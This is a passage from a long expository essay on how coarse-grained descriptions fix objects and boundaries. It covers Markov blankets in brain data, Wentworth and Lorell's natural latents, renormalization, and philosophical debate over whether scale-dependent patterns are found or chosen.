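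An internal state and its blanket make up a "particle". The program sets this particle aside and repeats the search until every state belongs to a particle. The states of all other particles are external to any given particle.

The program then drops the internal states, since particles influence one another only through their blankets. It looks for patterns of activity in each blanket and discards those that die away quickly. The slow patterns become the states of the next level, and the process repeats. The renormalising generative models described earlier work similarly but group variables by mutual information.

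Friston and colleagues tried this on brain scans from one volunteer, who watched moving dots for much of a roughly 19-minute session. The scans record changes in blood oxygen, from which the researchers estimated neural activity. They combined nearby points into 1,024 small regions, then fitted a linear model of the influences between them. The model excluded most connections longer than 32 millimetres, and a statistical test removed nearly 60% of the estimated connections.

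The 1,024 regions formed 57 particles at the first level, five at the next and one at the last. One of the 57 had a single internal state and 73 blanket states, and covered much of the visual cortex. Most of the five were about the size of a brain lobe. From one level to the next, particles became on average 2.13 times as wide and their activity lasted 2.37 times as long. The paper extrapolates this trend far beyond the data, down to the spines on a nerve cell and up to a scientific conference 310 metres across and four days long.

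*Markov blankets in the brain* (Hipólito, Ramstead and colleagues, 2021) argues that the same kind of partition applies to single neurons, brain regions and brain-wide networks. *Neural and phenotypic representation under the free-energy principle* treats a neuron's incoming synapses as its sensory states and its axon as an active state.

The brain study shows that the procedure can run on real data and produce regions that look anatomically sensible. It is weaker evidence that blankets recur in the brain itself, because the program assigns every state to a particle at each level and so would produce particles from almost any table of influences. The slowing is also partly built in, because the program discards fast patterns.

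The result doesn't contradict the grid calculation, either. Summing out a spin creates new couplings between the spins around it, whereas Friston and colleagues keep the existing influences between blanket patterns without adding any for routes that ran through the discarded states. This is a reasonable approximation if the discarded activity is weak or dies away fast enough. They suggest fitting a new model at each level to test whether the coarse signals have the predicted blankets, but they left this for later work.

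### Objections and replies

Friston and colleagues themselves raise the objection that starting from different internal states, or allowing more of them in each particle, would give a different partition, and that there are "a vast number" of possible partitions. They suggest either looking for features that many partitions share or finding a rule for choosing the best one, though they leave open whether a best one exists. The published particles come from a single volunteer, so testing other people and other tasks would help.

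*Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) raises another objection, arguing that a gap between inside and outside in the table of influences does not guarantee a blanket. It uses two standard models of systems out of equilibrium, which are systems that a constant drive, such as food for an animal, keeps from settling down. The intuition that a gap guarantees a blanket comes from networks without loops, whereas animals and their surroundings affect each other. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2020) adds that a system can meet either of two of the published definitions of a blanket without meeting the other.

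Suppose a bird hides a seed under one of two stones and flies away. Its memory and the seed's position share one bit of information, but nothing in its present sensations or movements reveals which stone it chose. The current state of its eyes and muscles therefore does not make the inside of the bird conditionally independent of the outside. Their full history might, because it includes the moment when the bird hid the seed.

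The proof in *Parcels and particles* covers systems in which the activity of each state decays quickly relative to the strength of the influences between states, so that little of the past remains. But the reduction keeps the patterns that decay most slowly at each level. The proof may therefore apply less well at coarser levels, unless the influences between particles weaken at least as quickly as the decay rates fall.

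A learner can detect some of the missing memory by checking whether the past improves its predictions. *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (Atay, Banisch and colleagues, 2016) proves that the coarse past cannot add more information to a prediction from the present coarse state than the present fine state would, provided the fine state contains everything relevant about the past. If a robot's earlier surroundings help predict its next turn, its present coarse description must therefore be missing something at least that informative, such as the hidden bit. But a coarse description can also lack useful detail that the past does not reveal.

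Other critics doubt that everything interesting has a blanket. A candle flame, for example, keeps its shape while the gas in it is constantly replaced, so no fixed set of molecules forms its edge. *One person's modus ponens* (2022), a reply to an article by Raja and colleagues, argues that nearly all systems with enough variables have blankets "in the appropriate sense". These are soft blankets, which let some influence through and allow material to be exchanged.

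The reply deals with the flame, but if nearly every large system has a blanket, having one does little to distinguish an agent from anything else. In the magnet, for example, any closed ring of spins on the original grid is an exact blanket for the spins inside it, even if the ring cuts across several domains. A learner looking for objects would need a further reason to prefer one ring to another, such as unusually strong ties among the spins inside it.

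Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues object to inferring a physical boundary from a model. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) explains that they distinguish "Pearl blankets", named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, from "Friston blankets". A Pearl blanket is a tool for working out which variables in a model matter for predicting others, while a Friston blanket is supposed to be a real boundary between a system and its surroundings. Finding a Pearl blanket in a model of brain scans does not establish that there is a Friston blanket in the brain.

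*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations* accepts that the distinction is useful but replies that modelling choices are often part of a scientific explanation. Ramstead (2021), in *The empire strikes back*, also disputes the sharp division, drawing on instrumentalism, the view that scientific models are tools rather than literal pictures of the world. This defends the use of blankets in models but gives up the claim that finding a blanket is enough to locate a physical edge. An experimenter would need to intervene to support that claim, for example by holding the supposed blanket fixed, changing something outside it and checking whether the inside responds.

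Newer work tries to follow boundaries that move. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) defines a type of object by the statistics of its blanket over time, so two objects count as the same type if their blankets behave alike. This definition suits a flame or a traffic jam better than a fixed list of parts does. But an object's blanket can behave differently in different surroundings, so two learners that study the same kind of object in different places could classify it differently, even at the same resolution.

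## What learners at different resolutions can translate

Two learners can predict the same events equally well and still explain them with different hidden variables. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) proved that a learner can always compute one kind of variable, which they call a natural latent, from another learner's hidden variables, whichever ones the other has chosen. Their theorem assumes that both learners observe the same things, but part of it also holds for learners with different resolutions.

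### Mediation and redundancy

A latent is a variable that a learner does not observe but includes in its model to explain what it does observe. Someone who tosses a bent coin sees only heads and tails, and may explain them by the coin's bias. A latent Λ is natural over two observed parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, if it meets two conditions.

Mediation means that the parts are independent given Λ, just as the inside and outside of a system are independent given its Markov blanket.

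Redundancy means that each part alone is enough to work out Λ:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Wentworth and Lorell's example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a container. Let X₁ and X₂ be the positions and velocities of all the atoms in two well-separated chunks of the gas. Collisions scramble the atoms so thoroughly that X₁ gives no information about X₂ beyond the temperature, so temperature mediates. It is also redundant, because a learner can measure it in either chunk. A cubic micrometre of argon at room temperature and pressure contains about 25 million atoms, and a learner can estimate the temperature from their speeds to within about 0.05°C.

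A Markov blanket need not be redundant. In the chain A – B – C with K = 1, A agrees with its blanket B only 88% of the time. A therefore does not determine B, so B is not a natural latent.

The same two conditions apply to rigid objects. If someone slides a wooden chair across a room, a learner who knows the chair's shape and where one splinter belongs on it can work out the chair's position and orientation from that splinter alone. Given the position and orientation, the small vibrations of the chair's separate pieces are roughly independent. Position and orientation are therefore an approximate natural latent over the pieces. This suggests finding an object's boundary by enclosing all the pieces that reveal the same position and orientation. The isolated pairs of spins that Koch-Janusz and Ringel's program discarded would also count as objects by this test.

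### Why a mediator determines a redundant variable

Wentworth and Lorell prove that if a latent Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and another latent Λ′ is redundant over them, then Λ determines Λ′.

Given the value of Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so anything computed from X₁ is independent of anything computed from X₂. But Λ′ can be computed from either part, and the two results always match. Independent results can always match only if neither varies, so each value of Λ allows only one value of Λ′.

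The published proof makes the same argument with diagrams, attaching one copy of Λ′ to each part and showing that Λ mediates between the two copies. Wentworth and Lorell explain in the online discussion of *Natural Latents* that the argument needs at least two parts, because with only one there is no second copy.

A natural latent is the smallest mediator, since every other mediator contains all its information. It is also the largest redundant variable. Two natural latents over the same parts determine each other, so they carry the same information even if learners express it differently.

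When the conditions hold only approximately, the uncertainty that remains about Λ′ once Λ is known is at most

ε_med + 2ε_red

Here ε_med is the information that the parts still share once Λ is known, and ε_red is the uncertainty about Λ′ that can remain after seeing one part. Wentworth and Lorell consider two batches of 1,000 tosses of the same coin, whose bias is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Λ is the bias, and Λ′ records whether heads or tails was more common in the first batch. The second batch nearly always has the same majority, so seeing it leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Λ′, mostly because of coins that are close to fair. Knowing the bias therefore leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

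The theorem's main assumptions are that two learners give the observables the same probabilities and divide them into the same parts. Each learner's latents must also account for all the dependence between those parts. If these conditions hold and one learner uses a natural latent, the other learner's latents determine it.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no other kind of mediating latent has this guarantee. X₁ is a mediator, because a learner that knows X₁ completely can learn nothing more about it from X₂. X₂ is a mediator for the same reason. The other learner could use either as its latent, so a variable guaranteed to be computable from that latent must be computable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

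### A coarse learner and a fine one

Learners with different resolutions don't register the same observables, so we have to relax the first assumption. Suppose each of the coarse learner's observables is a function of one part of what the fine learner sees, so that Y₁ = g₁(X₁) and Y₂ = g₂(X₂). In the gas, X₁ could be the state of every atom in a chunk and Y₁ the reading of a thermometer there. Suppose also that both learners assign the same probabilities to the possible readings.

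If a latent makes X₁ and X₂ independent, it also makes Y₁ and Y₂ independent, because separate calculations on independent quantities give independent results. The fine learner's latent therefore also mediates between the coarse observables, so it determines the coarse learner's natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell do not state this result, but it follows from their theorem. The approximate version also holds. A coarse reading cannot contain more information than the state it comes from, so ε_med does not grow, and ε_red is the coarse learner's own error.

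The coarse learner's parts can also be larger than the fine learner's. If a latent makes a thousand small chunks of gas independent, it also makes any two separate groups of them independent. The argument fails only if a fine part contributes to two coarse ones.

Translation in the other direction can fail. Suppose X₁ and X₂ share two bits, *a* and *b*, and the coarse sensor registers only *a*. The fine learner's natural latent is the pair (*a*, *b*), while the coarse learner's is *a* alone, so *b* is lost. The same can happen with a gas that exchanges heat and atoms with its surroundings. Distant chunks of the gas share a temperature, a pressure and a density, and any two of these fix the third. A learner with only thermometers could find the temperature but not the pressure.

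The coarse learner can still have an exact natural latent where the fine learner has only an approximate one. Suppose two parts share *a* exactly, and each also contains a second bit that matches the other part's second bit 90% of the time. If the fine learner leaves the second bits out of its latent, the parts still share 0.53 bits that the latent doesn't explain. If it includes one of them, a learner that sees only the other part has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it. A coarse learner that registers only *a* has neither problem, so *a* is an exact natural latent for it. The fine learner can always compute *a*, but it has less reason to treat *a* as a separate concept.

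### Noise and approximate latents

Exact natural latents hardly ever exist in noisy data. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) relates the two conditions, mediation and redundancy, to older measures from information theory. Wyner's common information measures the smallest latent that mediates exactly, and Gács–Körner common information measures the largest latent that is exactly redundant. An exact natural latent exists only if the two measures are equal. They differ for most probability distributions, including those of ordinary correlated Gaussian (bell-shaped) variables.

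*Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) points out that 1% noise is enough to separate the two measures. Two bits that agree 99% of the time share 0.92 bits of information, but the smallest exact mediator carries about 0.99 bits and the largest exactly redundant variable carries none. If a learner accepts an error of 0.08 bits, either bit can serve as a natural latent, so the practical question is how large the errors are.

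Approximation also raised a problem that took until 2026 to solve. An older, looser version of redundancy allows the latent some randomness of its own and requires only that, once a learner knows one part, the other part adds no information about the latent. In 2025, Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that whenever a looser latent exists, a strict one does too, with at most about nine times the error. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen describe working through that proof for about 20 hours before finding a fatal flaw.

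In 2026 Lorell used language models to produce a new proof that the strict latent's total error is at most 1,771 times the looser one's, and the proof-checking program Lean verified it. Others soon reduced the factor to 96, and numerical tests suggest that the true value is about 2. If a looser latent has an error of 0.001 bits, the first bound guarantees only that the strict one's error is at most 1.8 bits, a useless guarantee for a variable that carries only one bit. The factor of 96 lowers that limit to about 0.1 bits.

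### What "determined by" leaves open

A fine learner's latent can determine the temperature of a gas even if the learner has no concept of temperature. The complete state of one chunk, X₁, always mediates, so the learner could use it as its latent. For a cubic micrometre of argon, that is about 150 million numbers, three for each atom's position and three for its velocity. Temperature is one of countless functions of those numbers, and nothing in the latent distinguishes it from the others.

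Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons, both unproved intuitions, to expect learners to settle on natural latents anyway. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so a learner with limited memory that has to predict one part from another would tend to keep it and discard the rest. It is also the largest redundant variable, so a learner that cannot rely on any single input would tend to track it. The memory argument is stronger for a room full of gas than for a cubic micrometre of it, because no realistic memory could hold the complete state of the gas in the room.

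The guarantee can also fail when two learners divide the same observables into different parts. Suppose there are four coins, where the first always matches the second and the third always matches the fourth. One learner groups the first coin with the second and the third with the fourth. Its parts are independent, so its natural latent is empty. Another learner groups the first coin with the third and the second with the fourth, so its parts share two bits. Both learners see all four coins and agree on the probability of every outcome, but the first learner's latent gives no information about the second's.

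The first learner knows which coins match but treats the match as a detail inside one part, so the match plays no role in how the parts are related. Similarly, a learner whose smallest parts were whole rooms would not need a chair's position as a latent, because the position would be an internal detail of one room. Critics therefore argue that the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that many kinds of learner would converge on the same concepts, assumes a privileged way of coarse-graining.

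Sensors can also differ without one being coarser than the other. In Israeli and Goldenfeld's automaton of letters and digits, neither learner's observations are a function of the other's, so the theorem guarantees neither of them anything about the other's latents. Sensors that overlap are more promising. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* describes two people who watch the same room through cameras in opposite corners. If the two video feeds are treated as the two parts, the room's contents can be a natural latent between them, and each person can work it out from one feed. An object that a cupboard hides from one camera would not be part of that latent.

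### Learners that almost agree

Wentworth and Lorell had already found that two learners can nearly agree about the observables but have very different natural latents. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) considers a channel that carries a million random bits. One learner is almost certain that the output copies the input, and another is almost certain that the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in 10¹⁵. Their predictions differ by only about 50 bits of Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. Yet the first learner's natural latent contains a million bits and the second's is empty.

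This is less damaging than it sounds, because the two learners make opposite predictions. If they compared the first hundred bits of the input and output, one would have to revise its predictions. A commenter also argued that small amounts of evidence should sometimes change a learner's concepts. A short scientific paper, for example, can persuade researchers to divide up a subject in a new way.

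Wentworth and Lorell found a partial fix that constructs each learner's natural latent differently. The new latents still differ by about a million bits in content, but the learners agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of a latent implies about the data. A month later they proved a general bound of this kind, though it weakens as the number of parts grows.

Learners with different resolutions will often agree only approximately. A fine learner that can detect the bit controlling a delivery robot's next turn will predict the turn better than a coarse learner that can't. To match the coarse learner's probabilities, the fine learner would have to average over the bit as if it had not seen it.

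### Phase changes

Temperature can affect which variables are natural latents. For distant blocks of a magnet, the empty latent is natural above the critical temperature, and the magnet's overall direction of magnetization is natural below it.

Wentworth has remarked that a phase change alters both the value of a natural latent and what a learner has to compute from a chunk to find one. He treats the second change as the defining feature of a phase change. When a liquid freezes into a solid block, for example, a small piece reveals the position and orientation of the whole block, which no drop of the liquid could do. Two learners that had worked out how to translate between their concepts for the liquid would need new concepts for the solid.

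Close to the critical temperature, whether a learner needs a latent also depends on the distance between the parts it compares. In a magnet with a correlation length of 60 sites, blocks a thousand sites apart are practically independent, so a learner that compares them needs no latent. Blocks ten sites apart are still correlated, so a learner that compares them needs a latent to explain the correlation, though perhaps neither block determines it reliably.

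### A dog made of atoms

Redundancy depends on how large the parts are. A single gas atom carries some information about the temperature, but an estimate from its speed has a typical error of about 80%. Three tosses of a coin have no natural latent if each toss is a separate part, because one toss gives too little information about the bias. In both cases, a learner can fix this by using larger parts.

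Animals are harder. Ruthenis (2025), in *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1*, points out that a learner can't tell from a single atom that it belongs to a dog, since the same atom could be part of a cat. "Dog" is therefore not redundant over atoms. But the learner doesn't need all the atoms either, because a head, a paw or a strand of DNA would be enough. The number it needs depends on which atoms it samples, and it would need far fewer from a strand of DNA than from scattered points around the body.

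In an online discussion of this problem, Wentworth agreed that requiring every part to reveal the latent is too strict for everyday concepts. A weaker condition, that the latent can be worked out with any one part missing, is too loose, because a dog remains recognisable after losing far more than one atom. He wanted a condition in between, such as the dog being recognisable from most random samples of 2% of its atoms.

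Wentworth added that the simplest version of this condition doesn't work. A code can spread a message over many variables so that any 2% of them reveal it while a single one reveals nothing. Such a code needs each variable to be able to hold an enormous amount of information, so limiting their capacity might make the condition work.

The reply was that the percentage of a system a learner sees is the wrong measure, because it also matters which parts the learner sees. A few hundred consecutive letters usually reveal what a book is about, but the same number picked at random from throughout the book would reveal much less. Chapter titles reveal more about a book than an anecdote of the same length. To sample consecutive letters or neighbouring atoms, the learner must also already know which ones are close together. Scattered samples are sometimes better. In a tiny machine with many arms, the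 position of one arm might be compatible with both digging and travelling, while three atoms from different arms could show which the machine was doing.

Ruthenis proposes to build the concept in stages. A strand of DNA, the shape of a skull and the sound of a bark each reveal that an animal is a dog, and they are roughly independent once the animal is known to be a dog. "Dog" is then a natural latent over these features instead of over atoms. The features themselves depend on synergistic information, which a set of variables carries jointly but no smaller group of them carries. For instance, neither of two independent random bits reveals whether they match, but together they do.

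Even this works only within a limited range of possibilities. A dog-shaped head might belong to a statue, so the learner can infer a dog from the head only if it already knows it is looking at an ordinary animal. Ruthenis also acknowledges several gaps. If a learner records two bits and also whether they match, it uses three bits to describe two. The procedure considers every subset of the starting variables, and 100 variables have about 10³⁰ subsets. It also needs someone to supply suitable starting variables.

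*You can simply define redunds over collections of subsets*, a comment on the proposal, suggests a simpler route in which the learner searches for groups of variables that each reveal the same latent, without treating synergistic information separately. One set of atoms could then have several latents at different levels of organisation. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation also uses many latents, with a possible latent for every subset of the observables. In data that form four clusters in two larger groups, for example, some latents describe one cluster and others describe a whole group. If two learners' models both score perfectly on Eisenstat's measure, each latent in one model is a function of the corresponding latent in the other and the more general latents above it. His theorem covers more structure than Wentworth and Lorell's, but also assumes that both learners have the same observables.

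The dog problem is a smaller obstacle to translating the concept than to discovering it. Suppose a coarse learner treats the skull, the bark and the DNA as separate parts, and "dog" is its natural latent over them. Any latent that makes all the atoms independent also makes those larger parts independent, so it determines whether the animal is a dog. A fine learner's model would therefore contain this information even if the learner had never grouped atoms into skulls. But a latent that explains every dependence among a dog's atoms would have to be extremely detailed, and finding "dog" in it could be as hard as finding the temperature among 150 million numbers.

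Recognising an agent also requires knowing the direction of influence between it and its surroundings, which natural latents don't capture. For example, a bird's memory would share the same bit of information with the position of a hidden seed whether the bird hid the seed or watched another bird hide it. The bird acted on the world in the first case and only sensed it in the second. To tell the two cases apart, a learner would need to observe the hiding, or move a seed while the bird was watching.

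## What the cases share, and whether things at a given scale are found or chosen

In every case so far, a coarse description leaves out most of the detail. What happens to edges varies much more.

| Case | What a coarse learner keeps | What it loses | What happens to edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold magnet | Direction of each large domain | Small islands of reversed spins | Walls between large domains look thinner and straighter |
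| Magnet at its critical temperature | Temperature and applied field | Most other couplings | Small loops disappear, and the length of the others depends on resolution |
| Diffusing cloud | Drift and rate of spreading | Pattern of single hops | The outer limit disappears |
| Beta decay | One coupling, G_F | The W boson | The theory has none |
| Traffic (rule 184) | Number of cars in each block | Exact positions | Jams keep their edges to within a block |
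| Midge swarm | Average velocity and spin | Individual insects | The inertial theory has none |
| Dominoes with added pairs of spins | Direction of the field | Single dominoes and isolated pairs | The most sharply bounded objects disappear |
| Turbulent air | How often gusts of each strength occur | The path of a particular gust | Eddies come in every size, with no gap between scales |
| Organism | A few switches, such as a gene variant | Most molecular detail | The body's surface survives, but the agent boundary can fail |
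| Wooden chair | Position and orientation | Vibrations of its pieces | The edge encloses the pieces that reveal the same position |

### Laws and states

For the magnets, the cloud and beta decay, physicists can calculate which parameters survive coarse-graining and which fade. The calculation explains less about boundaries, because the renormalization group mostly ranks the parameters of a law, and a boundary is a feature of a particular state. The law of an Ising magnet is its list of couplings, which determines how probable each arrangement of up and down spins is. A state is one of these arrangements, and domains and the walls between them exist only in states.

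The standard calculation, which Saatsi and Reutlinger (2018) set out in *Taking Reductionism to the Limit*, makes this plain. Let δu be the list of small differences between a magnet's couplings and their values at the fixed point. One step of coarse-graining changes it to

δu′ = T × δu

where T is a matrix, a square table of numbers. Each eigenvector of T is a combination of couplings that grows or shrinks independently of the others, by the factor *b*^*y*. Nothing in the calculation refers to the position of a spin. Two samples cut from the same magnet and held at the same temperature therefore follow the same flow, even if one has a single domain and the other has fifty.

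Kadanoff's majority vote acts on individual pictures, so we can follow a red island through it. But the new couplings depend on all possible pictures, most of which don't contain that island.

The law still limits which boundaries can exist. The couplings determine the surface tension, and therefore whether a wall between two large domains can stay thin, but not how many walls a particular magnet has or where they run. Similarly, engineers can use the theory of elasticity to calculate how steel of a given stiffness bends, but they have to supply the shape of the beam.

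The gap is wider for living things. Carbon, hydrogen and oxygen obey the same chemistry in a person as in a vat of broth with the same ingredients, so a method that ranks the parameters of that chemistry gives the same ranking for both. The person and the broth differ in how their atoms are arranged and in how much of its past each arrangement has preserved.

### One person at three resolutions

Suppose a learner registers density and movement at a resolution of nanometres and picoseconds (trillionths of a second). A cubic nanometre of water holds about 33 molecules, but a cubic nanometre of air is empty more than 97% of the time. The learner would therefore see the surface of dry skin as an abrupt drop in density. It would also see the membranes, about five nanometres thick, around tens of trillions of cells.

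The learner would have much more trouble seeing that the body moves as one thing. A push travels through soft tissue at roughly the speed of sound in water, 1,500 metres a second, or 1.5 nanometres per picosecond, so it takes about 200 million picoseconds to cross 30 centimetres of chest. If the learner's memory held a million successive frames, one per picosecond, it would find that pieces of tissue move together only over distances of up to about 1.5 millimetres. Sensing and acting would be slower still, since a single nerve impulse lasts about a millisecond, or a billion frames. The obstacle is memory rather than the fine detail itself, because a learner that could store enough frames could recognise the body as one thing.

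At a resolution of centimetres and seconds, an adult fills about 70,000 cubic centimetres that move together, so the object boundary is clear. The agent boundary is only partly visible. The learner could see someone walk around a puddle, but it could not detect speech, because the air vibrates a hundred or more times a second and moves by far less than a centimetre. Two people in conversation would seem to affect each other with nothing passing between them. The learner would have to infer a hidden channel, much as it would the hidden bit in a delivery robot.

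At a scale of kilometres and days, the person has almost no effect on anything the learner measures. An adult gives off about 100 watts of heat. Spread over a square kilometre, that is a ten-thousandth of a watt per square metre, compared with an average of roughly 200 watts per square metre from sunlight. Ten thousand people in that area would give off one watt per square metre, so the learner might detect a town. It could also detect one person's action if something amplified the effect. If someone opened the gates of a dam, for example, the learner would have a variable for the flood but none for the person who caused it.

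These results also depend on what the learner measures. If a telephone company recorded once a day which mast each phone had used, its data would have a resolution of about a kilometre and a day, yet it could follow one person for years because each phone has its own number. Someone had separated one customer from another before the data reached the company's computers.

### Summaries that the system fixes

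If a person can be obvious at one resolution and absent at another, do people discover such things or impose them? Wentworth answers that the system itself determines which summaries of it are useful, a view he calls "territory first". His example is again a gas, where a few numbers, such as energy, volume and the number of particles, contain everything that helps to predict its motion more than a short time ahead. *An Ontology of Representations* (Stakenborg, 2026) quotes his summary of this view to criticise it.

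The strongest case for this comes from how short that time is. In air, a molecule travels nearly 200 times its own diameter between collisions, so each collision multiplies a small error in its path by a few hundred. A learner that knew every position to 20 decimal places could keep track of which molecules were about to collide for only roughly ten collisions, or between one and two billionths of a second. Doubling the number of decimal places would only double the time. Once that time has passed, the learner can use only what collisions leave unchanged. This argument doesn't depend on the learner's senses, its memory or what it wants to know.

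For solid objects such as the chair, the forces that hold the pieces together take the place of collisions. Under the assumptions of the natural latent theorem, another learner's model must also determine the chair's position.

But even for a gas, the best summary depends on how far ahead a learner must predict. To predict only the next ten picoseconds, a learner would do better with positions and velocities than with temperature, because few molecules collide in that time. Temperature is the right summary only for longer predictions. Organisms are harder to fit into this view because they preserve some details that would be lost in a gas.

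### Real patterns at their own scale

On another view, what exists depends on scale but is no less real for that. Dennett proposed in 1991 that beliefs are real patterns in what people do. Talking about someone's beliefs lets others predict that person's behaviour with far less effort than calculating what every atom does.

*Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond* (Wallace, 2024) applies the idea to a sealed box of fluid a few centimetres across. One description lists the positions and velocities of about 10²⁴ atoms, which takes 6 × 10²⁴ numbers, and includes no fluid. Another treats the contents as a continuous fluid without atoms and needs only a few smooth functions, for density, pressure and temperature.

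In the clearest derivations of fluid theory that Wallace knows, the fluid corresponds to the longest-wavelength variations in how its atoms are distributed, so it is closer to a pattern in the atoms than to all the atoms taken together. Calling the fluid a convenient fiction would also be odd, because atoms, like everything else that a tested theory describes, are patterns in something finer. Wallace instead uses what he calls Dennett's Criterion, which counts a pattern as a real thing if theories that include it are useful for explanation and prediction.

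This seems to make existence depend on what is useful to somebody. Wallace replies that a few variables of the atoms approximately obey the equations of fluid flow, which don't involve the other variables. This is a mathematical fact and "there is nothing pragmatic" about it, but how we describe it is partly a matter of convenience. For example, we can take density as basic and calculate the mass of each region from it, or the reverse. The equations are the same, and no experiment could favour either description. So the variables in this case are found, though we choose some of the vocabulary for describing them.

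James Ladyman and Don Ross wanted a definition of a real pattern that didn't mention usefulness. Ladyman and Lorenzetti quote the 2007 definition in *Effective Ontic Structural Realism*. In its simpler form, the definition says that a pattern is real if it meets two conditions. It has to support predictions about new cases from at least one physically possible perspective, which need not be human. It also has to describe some structure more briefly than a point-by-point record would, and capture something about that structure that a learner with that perspective would otherwise miss. Ladyman and Ross add that claims about what exists hold relative to a scale, so there are mountains at the scale of landscapes but not at the scale of quantum particles.

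If a short description were the only test, too many things would count as real. In *Patterns All The Way Up*, Ladyman argues that scientists accept a new entity when independent kinds of measurement agree about it. Henri Poincaré accepted atoms after Jean Perrin had counted them by several unrelated methods and got matching answers. Geologists proposed tectonic plates to explain large-scale evidence from rocks and fossils, and accepted them after magnetic measurements of the ocean floor supported the same conclusion. Moving patterns in the Game of Life can't pass this test, because the grid provides only one kind of data. Ladyman therefore considers the game a poor guide to real things in this respect, although it is Dennett's main example.

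This requirement resembles redundancy in a natural latent, but Ladyman asks for agreement between kinds of measurement, while Wentworth and Lorell ask for agreement between parts. A chair meets both conditions, because we would infer the same location for it from different splinters, and from sight or touch.

On this view, real things can have vague edges. Ladyman points out that the number of tectonic plates depends on how one defines them, though everyone agrees about the major ones. Anyone who tried to locate their edges to the millimetre would have misunderstood what a plate is. A person's edges are vague too. Whether the air in the lungs or a flake of dead skin belongs to the body has no useful answer at nanometre resolution, and nobody needs to settle it when describing a person to the nearest centimetre.

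Dennett also considered a visiting scientist that could predict people atom by atom. Wallace recalls Dennett's conclusion that the scientist would still be missing something if it didn't know that beliefs and desires allow much simpler predictions. But this is an argument about explanation, and it gives the scientist no reason to look for beliefs if it already predicts everything it wants to.

### Choices made by the observer

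Stakenborg thinks both views understate how much the observer contributes, and starts with the gas because it is the best case for Wentworth. The entropy of a gas measures how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with its large-scale state. Positions and velocities vary continuously, so a physicist can count arrangements only after dividing the possibilities into cells, and the classical laws of motion don't determine how large the cells should be. Renormalization involves similar choices, including the shape of the blocks, the smallest scale to include, the variables to average over and the number of couplings to keep.

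Stakenborg next argues that theories at different scales don't join smoothly. The philosopher Robert Batterman calls the limits between them singular, meaning that behaviour at the limit differs in kind from behaviour near it. The bright lines on the floor of a swimming pool are an example. If light travelled strictly in rays, the brightness along these lines would be infinite. Because light is a wave, the brightness is finite and the lines have fine fringes, but physicists use the pattern of rays to explain where the fringes appear. Stakenborg concludes that physics may be a patchwork of theories, each with its own objects, and that combining data from all scales may never produce one set of concepts.

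The last argument concerns AI. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks trained in different ways are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Stakenborg accepts that the convergence is real but explains it differently. Most of these networks learn from what people chose to photograph and write, and they share a built-in preference for simple and smooth solutions. We would therefore expect them to represent dogs and chairs similarly, even if some other possible learners would not. A network trained only on the distribution of dark matter might develop concepts with no counterpart in ordinary photographs.

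### Do the choices change the answer?

Some choices of resolution don't affect what experiments measure. If a physicist halves the size of the already small cells used to count a gas's microstates, the entropy of every state of that gas rises by the same amount. Experiments measure differences in entropy, and these stay the same.

The choice of observables, by contrast, depends on what the learner can distinguish. Suppose a partition separates one mole of argon from one mole of a different isotope of argon. Removing the partition raises the entropy by 11.5 joules per kelvin for a learner that can tell the isotopes apart and by zero for one that can't. Both are right, because only the first could use the mixing to do work.

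The choice of blocks matters less than one might expect. Greenspan and colleagues point out that in physical systems many different notions of scale lead to the same large-scale theory, and that small changes to a method seldom spoil it. Averaging over boxes and averaging over wavelengths can give different couplings at the fixed point, but both give the same exponents when calculated correctly. Koch-Janusz and Ringel's program, which learned its own way of summarising blocks, also produced an exponent that matched the exact value within its margin of error.

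Physicists are free to choose only among methods that work, and not all do. Greenspan and colleagues give the example of removing spins from a square grid, which creates long-range couplings. Stakenborg could object that physicists keep the methods that give the answer they expect. But experimenters measure the exponents in real fluids and magnets without choosing any blocks, and their measurements agree with the calculations.

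This agreement is about laws, but whether a small island survives in Kadanoff's boxes still depends on where the boxes lie. Stakenborg's objection is therefore strongest for objects close to the limit of a learner's resolution.

Singular limits raise a harder question, because universality seems to need one. A critical fixed point has an infinite correlation length, and every real magnet is finite. Some philosophers have concluded that large-scale physics involves something that a theory of atoms can't supply. Saatsi and Reutlinger grant, for the sake of argument, that nobody can explain universality without fixed points, but deny that this conclusion follows. On their account, an explanation shows how the thing explained would differ if something else were different. The exponents would change if the magnet had a different number of dimensions, a different symmetry or longer-range forces,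 and these are all features of a finite magnet. The fixed point could not have been different, so it is a tool for finding what the exponents depend on and need not represent anything in the material.

Treating a magnet as infinite works because real samples are so large compared with their atoms. A magnet one centimetre across is about 30 million atoms wide, and its correlation length cannot exceed its width. Given the three-dimensional correlation-length exponent of 0.63, and ignoring constant factors, the magnet departs from the behaviour of an infinite one only when its temperature is within about one part in a trillion of the critical temperature.

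Saatsi and Reutlinger leave open whether large-scale explanations are independent in some weaker sense. They compare these explanations with the explanation of why nobody could cross each of Königsberg's bridges exactly once in a single walk. The reason is the number of bridges that meet at each piece of land, and studying the stones would not replace that explanation. If this counts as a failure of reduction, they say, such failures are so common that the renormalization group adds little to the case against reduction.

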